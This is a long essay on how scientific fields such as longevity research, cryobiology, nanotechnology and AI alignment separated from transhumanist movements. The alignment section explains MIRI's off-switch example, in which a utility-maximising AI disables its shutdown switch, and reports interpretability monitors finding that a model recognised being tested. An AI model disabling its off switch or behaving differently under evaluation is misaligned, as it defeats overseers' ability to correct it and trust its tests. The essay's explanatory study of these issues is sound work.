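Private money made it easier for scientists to talk this way. Altos Labs, which launched in 2022 with $3 billion, works on cell reprogramming. An adult cell has the same DNA as the embryo it came from but uses different genes. Researchers can return the cell to an embryo-like state by switching on a few genes that are active in embryos. Activating these genes more briefly may undo some signs of age without changing the cell's type, but too much reprogramming can cause tumours. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five* (2025) reports that reprogramming has extended the remaining lives of old animals. Even so, Altos describes its mission as reversing disease and restoring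 the health of cells, and does not promise longer lives.

Academics have become bolder as well. In *The ethics case for longevity science*, Han and de Magalhães (2026) argue that the burden of proof now lies with people who defend "forced ageing". Their moral case resembles the transhumanists', but unlike them, they expect progress in small steps and consider a single breakthrough that ends ageing highly unlikely.

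### The trials in 2026

No regulator has approved a drug for slowing human ageing. In 2022 Eric Verdin, who runs the Buck Institute for Research on Aging, predicted that geroscience would produce its first approved treatment within five years. Fight Aging!'s *The Anti-Longevity Rhetoric that Characterizes Much of Aging Research* quotes him describing his approach as "let's underpromise and overdeliver".

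This year's news about metformin has been disappointing. TIME's *An Antiaging Medicine Could Already Exist* (2026) still credits Barzilai with promoting the idea that existing drugs might lengthen life, but the metformin trial TAME has produced no results. The closest evidence comes from the Diabetes Prevention Program, a long-running trial that assigned people at high risk of diabetes to metformin, a placebo or a programme of diet and exercise. Two decades later, researchers counted the illnesses that 1,173 of them had developed. Live Well News' *Lifestyle cut chronic disease. Metformin did not* (2026) reports that the lifestyle group did best, while the metformin group fared the same as the placebo group.

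That does not rule out a benefit for other people, and some of the placebo group may have started taking metformin once they developed diabetes. But the drug did not improve the outcome that geroscientists care about most. A review described in Aging-US's *Metformin Emerges as a Promising Candidate at the Intersection of Aging* (2026) is more hopeful, but it concludes that researchers still need to find out which people's decline metformin would delay, and how to measure it.

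Other researchers have tried to shorten trials with ageing clocks, statistical models that estimate a person's biological age from chemical signs such as the proteins in blood. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) describes a trial of a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Six clocks showed a younger biological age. But lung disease may itself make a patient's blood look older, so a drug that only treated the lungs could lower the clocks' estimates without slowing ageing anywhere else. A trial in healthy people would avoid that problem.

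Reprogramming has also reached patients. *The Best of 2026, the deep dive*, a personal newsletter (Griffin, 2026), lists the reprogramming of cells inside human eyes among the year's advances. The eye is a sensible place to begin because it is small and enclosed, and doctors can measure whether sight improves. Success there would be far from making a whole person younger.

### Did the mainstream adopt SENS?

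In 2013 the biologist Carlos López-Otín and colleagues published "The Hallmarks of Aging", which became the field's standard list of the processes that drive ageing. It had nine entries, and the authors added three in 2023. To qualify, a process must appear in normal ageing, making it worse must speed ageing up, and easing it must slow ageing down and lengthen healthy life. *Why SENS makes sense*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that scientists first met SENS with scepticism and then accepted and "re-proposed" it. The lists do overlap:

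| Damage in SENS | Closest hallmark |
|---|---|
| Senescent cells | Cellular senescence |
| Lost cells | Exhaustion of stem cells |
| Mitochondrial mutations | Mitochondrial dysfunction |
| Mutations that cause cancer | Genomic instability |
| Waste inside cells | Failure to recycle cell parts |
| Waste outside cells | Failure to maintain proteins (in part) |
| Stiffened tissue | No separate entry |

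In *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*, García-Barranquero and Pérez-González (2025) find that SENS and the hallmarks framework rest on similar biology but use it differently. De Grey, who proposed SENS, considers ageing a disease and thinks a precise definition is unnecessary as long as the repairs work. The hallmarks framework defines ageing as a progressive loss of the body's integrity, treats it as a natural process rather than a disease, and aims to extend healthy life. Critics have pointed out that SENS lacks evidence that it would work in complex animals, and that the hallmarks give no order of priority for treatment.

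Senescent cells offer the best case that mainstream researchers adopted ideas from SENS. The SENS plan included clearing these cells in 2002, years before that became a popular line of research with its own start-ups. Fight Aging!'s *Why the Lingering Pockets of Hostility Towards SENS Rejuvenation Research?* (2016) says that anyone who still mocks SENS must have a selective memory. But biologists had studied these cells since the 1960s, and Judith Campisi, a leading expert on them, co-authored *Time to talk SENS*. De Grey had assembled his list from mainstream research, so a later list drawn from the same research was bound to look similar. Showing that the later list came from his would take evidence that the scientists who did the work got the idea, the training or the money from SENS.

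The hallmarks also include processes to which SENS gives less weight. One is the way cells sense nutrients, which metformin and diet affect and which SENS regards as a route to modest gains. Another is epigenetic change, which reprogramming aims to reverse. In 2006 Estep's group criticised de Grey for dismissing epigenetic changes, and investors have since put billions of dollars into reversing them. De Grey's supporters can fairly answer that reprogramming is still a kind of repair, and he was early in arguing that scientists should try to reverse ageing as well as slow it. But the most expensive attempt to do so targets changes he thought mattered little outside cancer.

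On this evidence, mainstream biologists mostly arrived at the biological ideas in SENS independently. SENS supporters probably contributed more to the desire to reverse ageing and to a few neglected projects, such as placing spare copies of mitochondrial genes in the cell's nucleus.

### What the modest language cost

Defenders of modest language can argue that the field was vulnerable because it depended on public grants, its name resembled that of a disreputable trade, and people were uneasy about its purpose. *Tragedy and delight* reports that questions from the public and journalists at a Royal Society meeting on ageing in May 2010 suggested that some were nervous about what the scientists hoped to achieve. The scientists could answer that their goal was "longer health", which few people would oppose. The field grew under that description, though nobody can show that it would have grown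 less under another.

De Grey thought this caution discouraged funders. Fight Aging!'s *The Curious Case of the Catatonic Biogerontologists* gives his account of a "triangular logjam" between scientists, funders and the public. Scientists avoid talking about large extensions of life because they fear losing their grants, funders see no public demand, and the public hears from scientists that such extensions are impossible. If he was right, each year of caution delayed treatments that would have saved many lives.

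Animal experiments make the harm from modest language look smaller. Ordinary biology laboratories achieved the largest life extensions so far, about tenfold in worms and 50 percent in mice, by changing genes. Such gains are smaller in larger, longer-lived animals, which is de Grey's best reason for trying repair instead. But he had private donors from early on, and repair has yet to produce a comparable result in mice. Repair research may well have lost some grants and recruits because of modest language. The public would have lost years of life only if that language had also held back a treatment that worked, and nobody has found one.

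## What the six histories share and where they differ

Biologists who study ageing kept their distance from transhumanists mainly to protect their grants and reputation. Cryobiologists and nanotechnology researchers had similar motives. The founders of AI wanted to get away from a rival's ideas, and conservation biologists never gave up their movement's cause.

| Field and movement | Who began the separation, and why | Research agenda | Recruitment | Credibility | Ambition |
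|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and cybernetics | AI's founders, who disagreed with Norbert Wiener and wanted their own name | Digital programs displaced feedback and, for decades, most work on neural networks | Students came through new computer science departments | Rose before the results did | Narrower but bolder: a machine that thinks |
| Human genetics and eugenics | Geneticists, over bad science and racial politics, then Nazi crimes | Medical and laboratory studies replaced pedigrees | Medical trainees, though eugenicists stayed for decades | Fell in the 1930s, rose after the war | Shrank from improving humanity to treating disease |
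| Conservation biology and environmentalism | Ecologists voted against lobbying in 1945, but conservation biologists later embraced the cause | Small populations, extinction risk, nature reserves | Scientists who shared the cause | Grew without a break from the movement | Unchanged: protecting the diversity of life |
| Cryobiology and cryonics | The Society for Cryobiology, to protect its reputation and on moral grounds | Little change | Some supporters of cryonics probably chose other careers | Nobody measured it | Unchanged: storing organs, perhaps whole mammals |
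| Nanotechnology and Drexler's movement | Scientists and officials, to protect their funding from public fear | Existing chemistry and physics under a new name, without assemblers | Mostly people who still called themselves chemists or physicists | Rose with Congress and universities | Vaguer: an industrial revolution with no particular machine |
| Longevity science and transhumanism | Biologists, to protect their grants and reputation | Delaying the diseases of old age, and lately reversing ageing | Grew, for reasons that are hard to separate | Won over funders, but has no approved drug | Shrank to "healthspan", then began to grow again |

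The evidence on recruitment is the weakest, because nobody surveyed newcomers before and after a separation to ask why they had joined.

### Credibility

AI, human genetics and nanotechnology all became more credible after they separated from their movements. Nanotechnology has kept its funders' trust for 25 years. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* reports a latest request of $1.45 billion and total funding of nearly $47 billion since 2001.

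Cryobiology counts against the idea that separation brings credibility. The Society for Cryobiology shut out promoters of cryonics in 1982, and nine years later Darwin, a cryonicist, described the discipline as struggling. Britain's Medical Research Council had stopped funding David Pegg, one of the two leading researchers on preserving organs, and the Society had long complained of a shortage of first-class talent. Darwin blamed the exclusion for much of this, but also admitted that Pegg had made no significant progress in nearly 15 years.

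Results seem to have mattered more. In October 2026, *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year* (Phelan, 2026) reported that University of Minnesota researchers had cooled the organs to −150 °C with minimal damage to their vital functions. Pig kidneys are similar in size and shape to human ones, so this goes well beyond the team's earlier success with rats. The Society had repealed its ban almost nine years before the report.

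Conservation biologists gained journals, degrees and public money while staying openly committed to their cause. Separation is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a field to become credible.

### Ambition

Human geneticists stopped talking about improving humanity, and for a time biologists stopped talking about much longer lives. The founders of AI, by contrast, stated their ambition openly. McCarthy's *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) says the name "artificial intelligence" was meant "to nail the flag to the mast", though Allen Newell and Herbert Simon went on calling their own work "complex information processing" for some years.

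McCarthy thought the bold name helped. When he and Marvin Minsky proposed an AI laboratory in 1958, they met enthusiasm "rather than a blank stare". He added that the organisations that resisted the name longest had contributed little to the subject. However, he was not a neutral judge, since his side had won the dispute over the name, and he admitted that he was relying on memory and had not checked documents.

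A field may lower its stated ambition when the goal alarms people it depends on. Controlled breeding, self-copying machines and very long lives all alarmed such people, whereas the military officials who paid for AI had no reason to ask for a humbler goal. This explanation fits most of the table, but an explanation that fits six cases is easy to find once their outcomes are known.

### Questions that came back

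Researchers have often returned to abandoned questions decades later, under another name. Neural networks came back as "deep learning", and Wiener's question about a machine's purpose came back in alignment research. American ecologists gave up campaigning for nature, and some of their successors later founded conservation biology. Drexler's supporters can point to an office of the US Department of Energy that has promoted "atomically precise manufacturing", according to the Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology*. The institute considers this the vision it was founded on.

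Brain preservation is a more recent example. In addition to the slices described earlier, German and colleagues vitrified whole mouse brains in place and found short-term recovery in the hippocampus. In IFLScience's *Can Cryopreserved Brains Be Brought Back?*, one of the researchers said the work's wider importance was in "cryomedicine", including storing organs for transplant. ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, supports a project to build libraries of working human brain tissue using "reversible cryostasis". ARPA-H's *ACCELERATE* page describes this as a way to study brain diseases and does not mention reviving the dead.

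Private investors have backed a goal closer to the cryonicists' own. Longevity.Technology's *Cryopreservation startup lands $58m to ‘pause biological time’* reports that Until Labs has raised over $100 million in total. The company is starting with organs for transplant, but its long-term goal is to show that whole-body preservation can be reversible.

Human genetics is the main exception, because the central question of eugenics, how a state should control who has children, has not returned to the field as a respectable research topic. Prenatal tests raise related worries, but parents decide whether to use them.

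This pattern of abandoned questions returning is also easy to find by accident. An old question and a new one can look alike if they are described loosely enough, and nobody keeps a list of questions that stayed abandoned, such as the phrenologists' question of which bump on the skull reveals which mental faculty. New tools like faster computers and nanowarming explain some of the returns better than softer attitudes do.

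### What happened to the movements

Cybernetics is the best example of a movement that survived separation and became more speculative. Its remaining members turned to the study of observers, and their society shrank. Cryonicists also carried on, but cryonics was speculative from the start, so it hardly shows a change. The case for it still depends on technology nobody has built. For example, Moen's *The case for cryonics* (2015) draws partly on future nanorobotics to argue that cryonics has a small but real chance of being feasible.

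This pattern has the least support of the four. Environmentalism is the clearest counterexample, because it became larger and more practical. Muehlhauser reports that the American movement had only two full-time lobbyists in 1969, while its twelve leading organisations employed 88 by 1985. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. Some futurists also became more cautious. The Foresight Institute played down self-copying machines, and Aubrey de Grey signed a declaration that expected only modest gains from the drugs then in development.

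An excluded movement can also find people in other professions who will consider its claims. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (McKenzie, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 334 American physicians. Their median estimate was a 25.5 percent chance that preservation under ideal conditions would keep enough information in the brain for future revival. In the early 1980s, the cryobiologists had put the chance of revival at zero in one of their draft statements.

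These figures measure different things, since a brain might keep the information and still be impossible to repair. More of the physicians called preservation implausible (47.0 percent) than plausible (27.9 percent), and few probably know much cryobiology. Even so, 70.7 percent supported giving dying patients blood thinners to improve preservation, so most did not treat the cryobiologists' rejection of cryonics as a reason to refuse help.

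### Muehlhauser's study

Muehlhauser wanted his 2017 study of young fields to guide funding for research on AI risk, so he looked for cases that resembled that research and had useful historical sources. His cases therefore do not represent young fields in general.

Two of Muehlhauser's cases, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, grew especially slowly. Advocates of both wrote for a broad public before doing much technical work. They also spoke dismissively of the nearest established scientists, cryobiologists and chemists, who might otherwise have supplied recruits and helped with funding. Muehlhauser thinks both habits provoked these scientists into boundary work. Some of the scientists also resented the publicity because they wrongly suspected it had brought in a lot of money.

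He stresses that he is "very uncertain" whether any of this slowed either field. Their slow growth may be entirely due to doubts about whether anyone can revive a frozen person or build an assembler. His account of the cryobiologists' hostility relies on Darwin, who he warns may be biased. His account of nanotechnology draws partly on conversations with early advocates, for which he has no publishable notes.

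Some details fit his explanation poorly. Drexler published a technical paper in 1981, five years before his popular book, although his fullest technical work came later. In cryonics, the cryobiologists' hostility may have come before the cryonicists' disparagement of them. Darwin says that cryonicists criticised cryobiologists only mildly until the mid-1970s, whereas cryobiologists were already pressing colleagues to cut ties with cryonics by early 1970. Darwin had an interest in telling it that way, but to the extent that Muehlhauser relies on his account, this part of it counts too. Popular writing also didn't do comparable harm to environmentalism. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* helped build the movement, though Carson could draw on research that other scientists had already done.

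Scientists may also have been hostile because some groups were already carrying out procedures rather than only funding research. Darwin compares cryonicists with people with spinal cord injuries, who began raising money in the early 1970s for research into regrowing the cord. Most doctors thought regrowth was impossible, but researchers welcomed the patients' support. Darwin's explanation is that these patients asked only for research funding, whereas cryonicists were already freezing people. Several cryobiologists told the cryonicists that they would have no quarrel with them if they stopped freezing people and paid for basic research instead. Biologists who study ageing likewise campaigned against clinics that were already selling treatments. This doesn't explain the hostility to Drexler, who was not selling anything.

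Muehlhauser also misdates the National Nanotechnology Initiative, saying that President George W. Bush created it in 2003. President Clinton announced it in January 2000, and the initiative's official *History* traces it to his budget proposal for 2001. The law that Bush signed in December 2003 gave existing programmes a legal basis, as the White House's *President Bush Signs Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) explained. The mistake is understandable, because the initiative's own website describes it as "officially created" in 2003.

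Richard Smalley dismissed the futurists in testimony in 1999, but he made his best-known attacks on Drexler in 2001 and 2003, after Congress had begun funding the initiative. Those attacks cannot have helped scientists win the initial funding. They are better evidence that scientists turn on a movement when they have something to protect.

### Why cause is hard to show

With only six cases, a pattern that holds in four of them is weak evidence that separation had an effect, even before allowing for any links between the cases. If separation had no effect and each of the four patterns had an even chance of appearing in each case, any one pattern would still fit at least four cases with a probability of 22/64, or about 34 percent. The chance that at least one of the four patterns would do so is 1 − (42/64)⁴, or about 81 percent.

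Historians also tend to write about fields that survived, which probably makes separation look safer than it is. In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy noted that a fuller history of AI would include the "also-rans", people whose ideas won no acceptance and who dropped out. Whole fields can disappear in the same way, because researchers who left a movement, lost its donors and closed their laboratory probably left no society or journal to record what happened. Heinz von Foerster's laboratory in Illinois is an unusual case because it failed but people who knew it wrote its history.

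Some ideas may also have failed because they were wrong. If an assembler can't be built, Drexler would have failed even if he had been more polite to chemists. The ideal test would compare how the same idea fared in places where scientists treated its supporters differently. Nanotechnology comes closest to such a test, and cryonics has nothing comparable. Drexler's programme did no better in Asia and Europe than in the United States, but few people anywhere tried the basic experiments.

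Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a field that has already found money and jobs elsewhere can risk offending its movement. And some fields grow for reasons that have little to do with strategy. Muehlhauser describes how supporters of neoliberalism, which favours free markets and limited government, spent decades developing and spreading their ideas. But their policies also tended to benefit large companies and rich people, who could pay for the work. The same strategy might fail for a cause with no wealthy beneficiaries. Steven Teles, who wrote a history of the American conservative legal movement, warns against making "carbon copies" of its organisations because the most successful ones responded to that movement's particular weaknesses.

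### Overlapping circles

Cryonics, nanotechnology, longevity science and AI safety all drew on overlapping transhumanist circles. Drexler advised the cryonics organisation Alcor. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil sided with Drexler and predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would help lengthen human life. Cryonics magazine (2019) described João Pedro de Magalhães, who later co-wrote an ethical case for longevity science, as an established researcher in "life extension and cryonics circles alike". The *Scientists’ Open Letter on Cryonics* has signatories from nanotechnology and computing as well as cryobiology. Muehlhauser had worked with an early alignment organisation before he compared these fields.

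Longevity scientists won public money for a version of what transhumanists wanted, while cryonicists won very little. The difference is better explained by their results than by their supporters' manners or reputation, since the two causes shared many supporters. Biologists could show longer lives in worms and mice, but cryonicists had no revived patient.

But the overlap also means that these cases are not independent. Cryonicists look to molecular nanotechnology for a possible way to revive their patients, as TORCH notes. If assemblers are impossible, that one fact would help explain why both programmes failed. Distrust could also spread between the fields. For example, Drexler's public support for cryonics might have turned some scientists against his nanotechnology.

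## How alignment research changed its questions

Alignment research grew out of the same transhumanist circles as cryonics and Drexler's nanotechnology, but it has moved much further from its original questions than either has. In the early 2000s, its founders asked what an ideally rational agent would be like. Most alignment researchers now run experiments on language models that companies are already selling or about to release.

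### From mailing lists to an institute

In the 1990s, transhumanists argued about machine intelligence on email lists such as Extropians. One of the regulars, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a machine smarter than people as soon as possible. He came to think such a machine would probably be lethal unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals, and by 2005 the institute had turned to that problem. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Many of its supporters first read its ideas on LessWrong, which opened in 2009.

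The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about AI risk to academics and executives outside the transhumanist movement. At about the same time, effective altruists began to fund research on AI risk and wanted to know what each project would achieve.

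### An ideal agent with safe goals

MIRI's researchers wanted to understand intelligent agents in general before anyone built a dangerous one. They started from the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible results weighted by their probabilities.

Even an off switch causes trouble in this theory. Suppose a machine values finishing its task at 100 and being switched off at 0, and expects a 10 percent chance that its operators will switch it off. Leaving the switch alone is worth 90. If the machine can disable the switch and lose only 1 point of value by doing so, disabling it is worth 99, so it will. Its designers could add a bonus of 100 for being switched off, making it worth 100 to leave the switch alone. But the machine would now do equally well with a broken switch, so it has no reason to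 keep the switch working. If the bonus is slightly too large, the machine will try to get itself switched off. Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI analysed schemes of this kind in a 2015 paper on "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to let people correct it, and found none that fully worked.

Other MIRI papers asked how an agent should reason about mathematical statements it has not had time to prove, and how two programs that can read each other's code might cooperate. None of this work required training a neural network. The researchers hoped to answer Norbert Wiener's question about a machine's purpose before the machine existed. Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that people at MIRI doubted anyone could make an ordinary AI system safe, and took this as a reason to try building a safe one themselves.

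### Vases, mops and language models

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit with setting the field's early technical agenda. It defined its subject as unintended harm from badly designed AI systems. Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to take the quickest route, or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up. The robot might also try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or fail when moved from an office to a factory. It also has to learn from a person who cannot check everything it does.

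A machine learning researcher could study any of these problems with the software available in 2016 and without holding any view about superintelligence, which made the field much easier to join.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, gave the main argument for working this way. He thought that people might build a machine as capable as themselves by scaling up existing methods, without discovering anything fundamental about intelligence. If so, experiments on existing methods would also teach researchers something about that dangerous machine. Ngo accepts that events have borne out the forecast, but objects that Christiano treated a deeper theory of agents mainly as a way to build a different kind of AI, when it might also help to align the ordinary kind.

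In 2026 a contributor to LessWrong tried to measure the change by compiling a table of 323 events in the field's history between 2005 and June 2026, including grants, publications, public statements and the founding of organisations. Each entry lists the line of research, a primary source and the compiler's confidence in the entry. Work on foundations and strategy, including MIRI's theory and Bostrom's broader studies of risk, fell from 67 percent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026. Technical work on safety, most of it experimental, rose to about 60 percent.

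Those percentages represent very few events. The table has only nine events for the first period, so 67 percent is six of them. It has 82 for the last period, excluding grants, so 6 percent is about five. On these figures, the older kind of work hardly shrank while the rest of the field grew. The compiler also warns that the table counts only the events collected, and that the search covered recent years in far more detail than early ones. The table is therefore poor evidence of how many people did each kind of work.

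In 2024, Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy. A few researchers, including Ngo, still work on the theory of agents and think their work is going well.

### How human feedback became a product method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best example of absorption in alignment research. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward, which a programmer has to define. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a polite answer, but people can usually recognise one, so RLHF uses their judgements to build the reward.

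Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated the method in 2017. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was closer to what they wanted. A second program, the reward model, learned to score the clips in a way that predicted these choices. If clips A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a one-point lead for A gives 73 percent. The robot then practised using the reward model's scores instead of a person's judgments. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without a written definition of a backflip.

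The inventors of RLHF saw it as a first step. It works only while people can tell good behaviour from bad, and the inventors expected AI systems to become too advanced for people to judge. They therefore also worked on "scalable oversight", ways of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. In one proposal, called debate, two copies of a system argue about an answer in front of a human judge. The judge may be unable to check the answer directly but may still see which side's argument fails.

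The first step turned out to be commercially valuable. Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan 2021), and researchers there applied RLHF to language models. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. For InstructGPT, released in 2022, OpenAI first trained a model to imitate answers that people had written, then had people rank its outputs and trained it against a reward model based on those rankings. A separate project, WebGPT, used similar training for a system that looked things up online. A researcher from that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

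ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and other companies soon trained their chatbots in much the same way. The genealogy's compiler searched preprints for RLHF, reward models and related terms, and found 25 papers from 2021, 43 from 2022, 275 from 2023, 1,010 from 2024 and 1,777 from 2025, a 71-fold increase in four years. Over the same period, the compiler's count of all AI safety papers rose about 11-fold, from 351 to 3,813. The search terms also cover newer techniques that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model.

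Unlike most absorbed methods, RLHF kept its name, but it lost its connection with its original purpose. An engineer can now use it to make a chatbot more pleasant without thinking about systems that outgrow human judgement. Control engineers did something similar with the mathematics of feedback, which they took from a neighbouring discipline. With RLHF, alignment researchers themselves brought the method into the companies.

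Ngo says that, "to a first approximation", the next step in scalable oversight never came, and knows of only two principled attempts at OpenAI, neither of which went far. This claim is too broad for the whole field, since Anthropic still has a scalable oversight team. But the companies have put far more work into the commercially useful version.

### Ngo's charge

Many alignment researchers used to say they wanted to advance alignment faster than AI's general capabilities. In August 2026 Ngo argued that they had done more for capabilities than for alignment. He calls their approach "pragmatic alignment", which he describes as a habit of accepting almost any argument that a project would help on balance, and almost never challenging people who misused such arguments.

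His evidence comes from three companies. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to enlarge the GPT models partly because safety researchers needed a system that could discuss human values. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he and Jack Rae began the company's first large language model, Gopher, in 2020. Irving then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expected the method to fail and later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper described a general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment, but the company's researchers had to build the assistant before they could align it.

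Ngo is especially critical of arguments about an "overhang". According to these arguments, if people hold back now, unused computing power and easy improvements will pile up, and someone will later exploit them all at once. Faster progress today would therefore make progress slower and safer during the dangerous period. Ngo replies that safety researchers applied this argument to whichever kind of progress they happened to be working on, until hardly anything was left to slow AI down later. One commenter thought Ngo had misunderstood the argument, which was only that AI would improve more slowly once it was nearly dangerous, not that powerful AI would arrive later.

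In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defended his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He thought RLHF mattered little to the commercial success of AI, because training a model to imitate good dialogues works nearly as well. But he did not think all RLHF research was good, and he wanted people to stop treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment. He also told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, contrary to what critics have assumed.

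A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment. Another commenter doubted that the alignment researchers had made the difference, arguing that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialized in reinforcement learning and would have tried RLHF or something equally good anyway.

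Ngo sides with the critic. He cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to those from a version of GPT-3 with over 100 times as many parameters, which he says was trained by imitation. Beth Barnes, who works on AI evaluations, pointed out that InstructGPT had been trained to please the same kind of people who then judged it. Ngo first thought this changed little, but later conceded that it might greatly shrink the advantage.

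Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote the most detailed reply to Ngo's post. He agreed that alignment work had made AI more valuable and so sped up its development, but thought this was almost unavoidable, because many of the faults that customers notice are failures of alignment. He also defended starting with RLHF, arguing that if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had worked, they could not have known whether the debating helped or only the human judgements that came with it. He thought Ngo had left out the benefits. Today's models mostly don't do the damage they could, write out their reasoning in words that people can monitor, and can help with research that is hard to score automatically.

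Jan Kulveit, who leads an alignment group in Prague, says that in early 2023 his group saw several easy ways to make language models more capable and chose not to write them up. The group got almost no credit for this, and for some years it had trouble keeping people and raising money. If that experience is typical, the field's agenda would have drifted towards capabilities even without dishonest reasoning, because the people who held back were less able to hire and publish.

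Ngo withdrew a remark that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on scaling, after learning that OpenAI had delayed it for about six months. He was also surprised to learn that Yudkowsky, usually a severe critic of such work, had praised an early paper that used human feedback to train models to summarize text. That moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time. He still argues that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend should not be trusted with power, though he does not claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

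His history shows convincingly that people who cared about alignment helped build the first chatbots at all three companies, but it is much weaker on what would have happened without them. Schulman's interest in reinforcement learning did not depend on the alignment movement, and neither did the commercial incentive to build a useful chatbot, so the researchers may have sped up ChatGPT's arrival by less than the critics suppose.

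### Ideas that crossed over, and ideas that did not

Machine learning researchers adopted methods such as RLHF more easily than the ideas behind them. Ngo's *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* uses "ontology" to mean the set of concepts a group of researchers thinks with. In classic reinforcement learning, a system's goal is the reward function that a programmer writes. Alignment researchers who talked about telling an AI in plain English what to do, and about whether it would really want to do it, were using concepts that this framework lacked.

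Machine learning researchers did adopt two of these ideas: giving an AI instructions in ordinary language, and "situational awareness", a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including whether somebody is testing it. In Ngo's account, the ideas became hard to avoid once language models followed instructions and described themselves as AI systems, and argument did little to spread them. Even then, he thinks, researchers added the new terms to their old concepts without working out how they fit together.

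Other ideas lost some of their meaning when they were presented to machine learning audiences. Alignment researchers distinguish the goal that training rewards from the goal a system learns, and call a mismatch "inner misalignment". For machine learning audiences, they described this as "goal misgeneralisation". In a 2022 experiment, a program learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right. Calling this a wrong generalisation suggests that the training had specified a right one. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same rewards, so the training had not specified which was right, and Ngo thinks the new name obscured this.

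Ngo also criticises OpenAI's 2023 work on "weak-to-strong generalisation", in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman machine. A commenter who remembered the project said it was meant to put alignment into terms that ordinary machine learning researchers could work on, and that this had not succeeded. Ngo thinks better of Owain Evans's research on "out-of-context reasoning", in which a model uses facts from its training that do not appear in the prompt, because putting alignment into those terms seems to have helped people design interesting experiments.

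Ngo concludes that alignment researchers should have paid less attention to machine learning's concepts and developed their own for longer. Frickel and Gross's theory implies nearly the opposite, since they expect a new movement to do better when its members use terms that people already in the field care about. Both can be right, because putting an idea in familiar terms may win recruits but also make the idea less clear. Ngo partly admits a drawback of his advice, which is that alignment researchers would lose some of the pressure to be precise that machine learning researchers put on them. One commenter dismissed newer work that Ngo favours, on the "personas" a model adopts, as stories that no evidence could refute. Another objected that researchers cannot wait for a perfect definition of a term such as "scheming" before they run experiments on it. The history of AI partly supports this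 objection, since the field's founders made progress for decades without agreeing on what intelligence is.

### Interpretability lowers its sights

Some of the most ambitious experimental work has been in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how the numbers inside a neural network produce its answers. In 2020 Olah and colleagues showed how an image-recognition network detected cars by combining its detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. Many researchers hoped eventually to explain a whole network this way, much as an engineer might recover a program's design from its compiled code. They could then look for dangerous goals directly instead of waiting for bad behaviour.

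By the mid-2020s, interpretability researchers' favourite tool was the sparse autoencoder. Each number inside a language model usually helps represent many different ideas. The autoencoder rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one idea.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing this tool on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the detector's training data. A much simpler method, a weighted sum of the model's raw activity, did this almost perfectly. Detectors built from the autoencoder's features did worse, especially on unfamiliar requests, and the team made the tool a lower priority. That December Neel Nanda and colleagues said in "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability" that the team had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer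 whole networks. They would instead choose problems that mattered for safety and judge their progress on tasks with measurable results.

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Jack Lindsey's "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026) reported that the team was turning from fully explaining neural networks towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but was having more success translating its internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already ran monitors based on such tools, though the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. In May 2026 Anthropic had described one of these tools, the natural language autoencoder, and used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6. The translated text indicated awareness of being tested in 16 to 26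 percent of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. This finding is useful even if nobody can trace the mechanism behind it, but it is harder to verify, because researchers have less to check the translation against.

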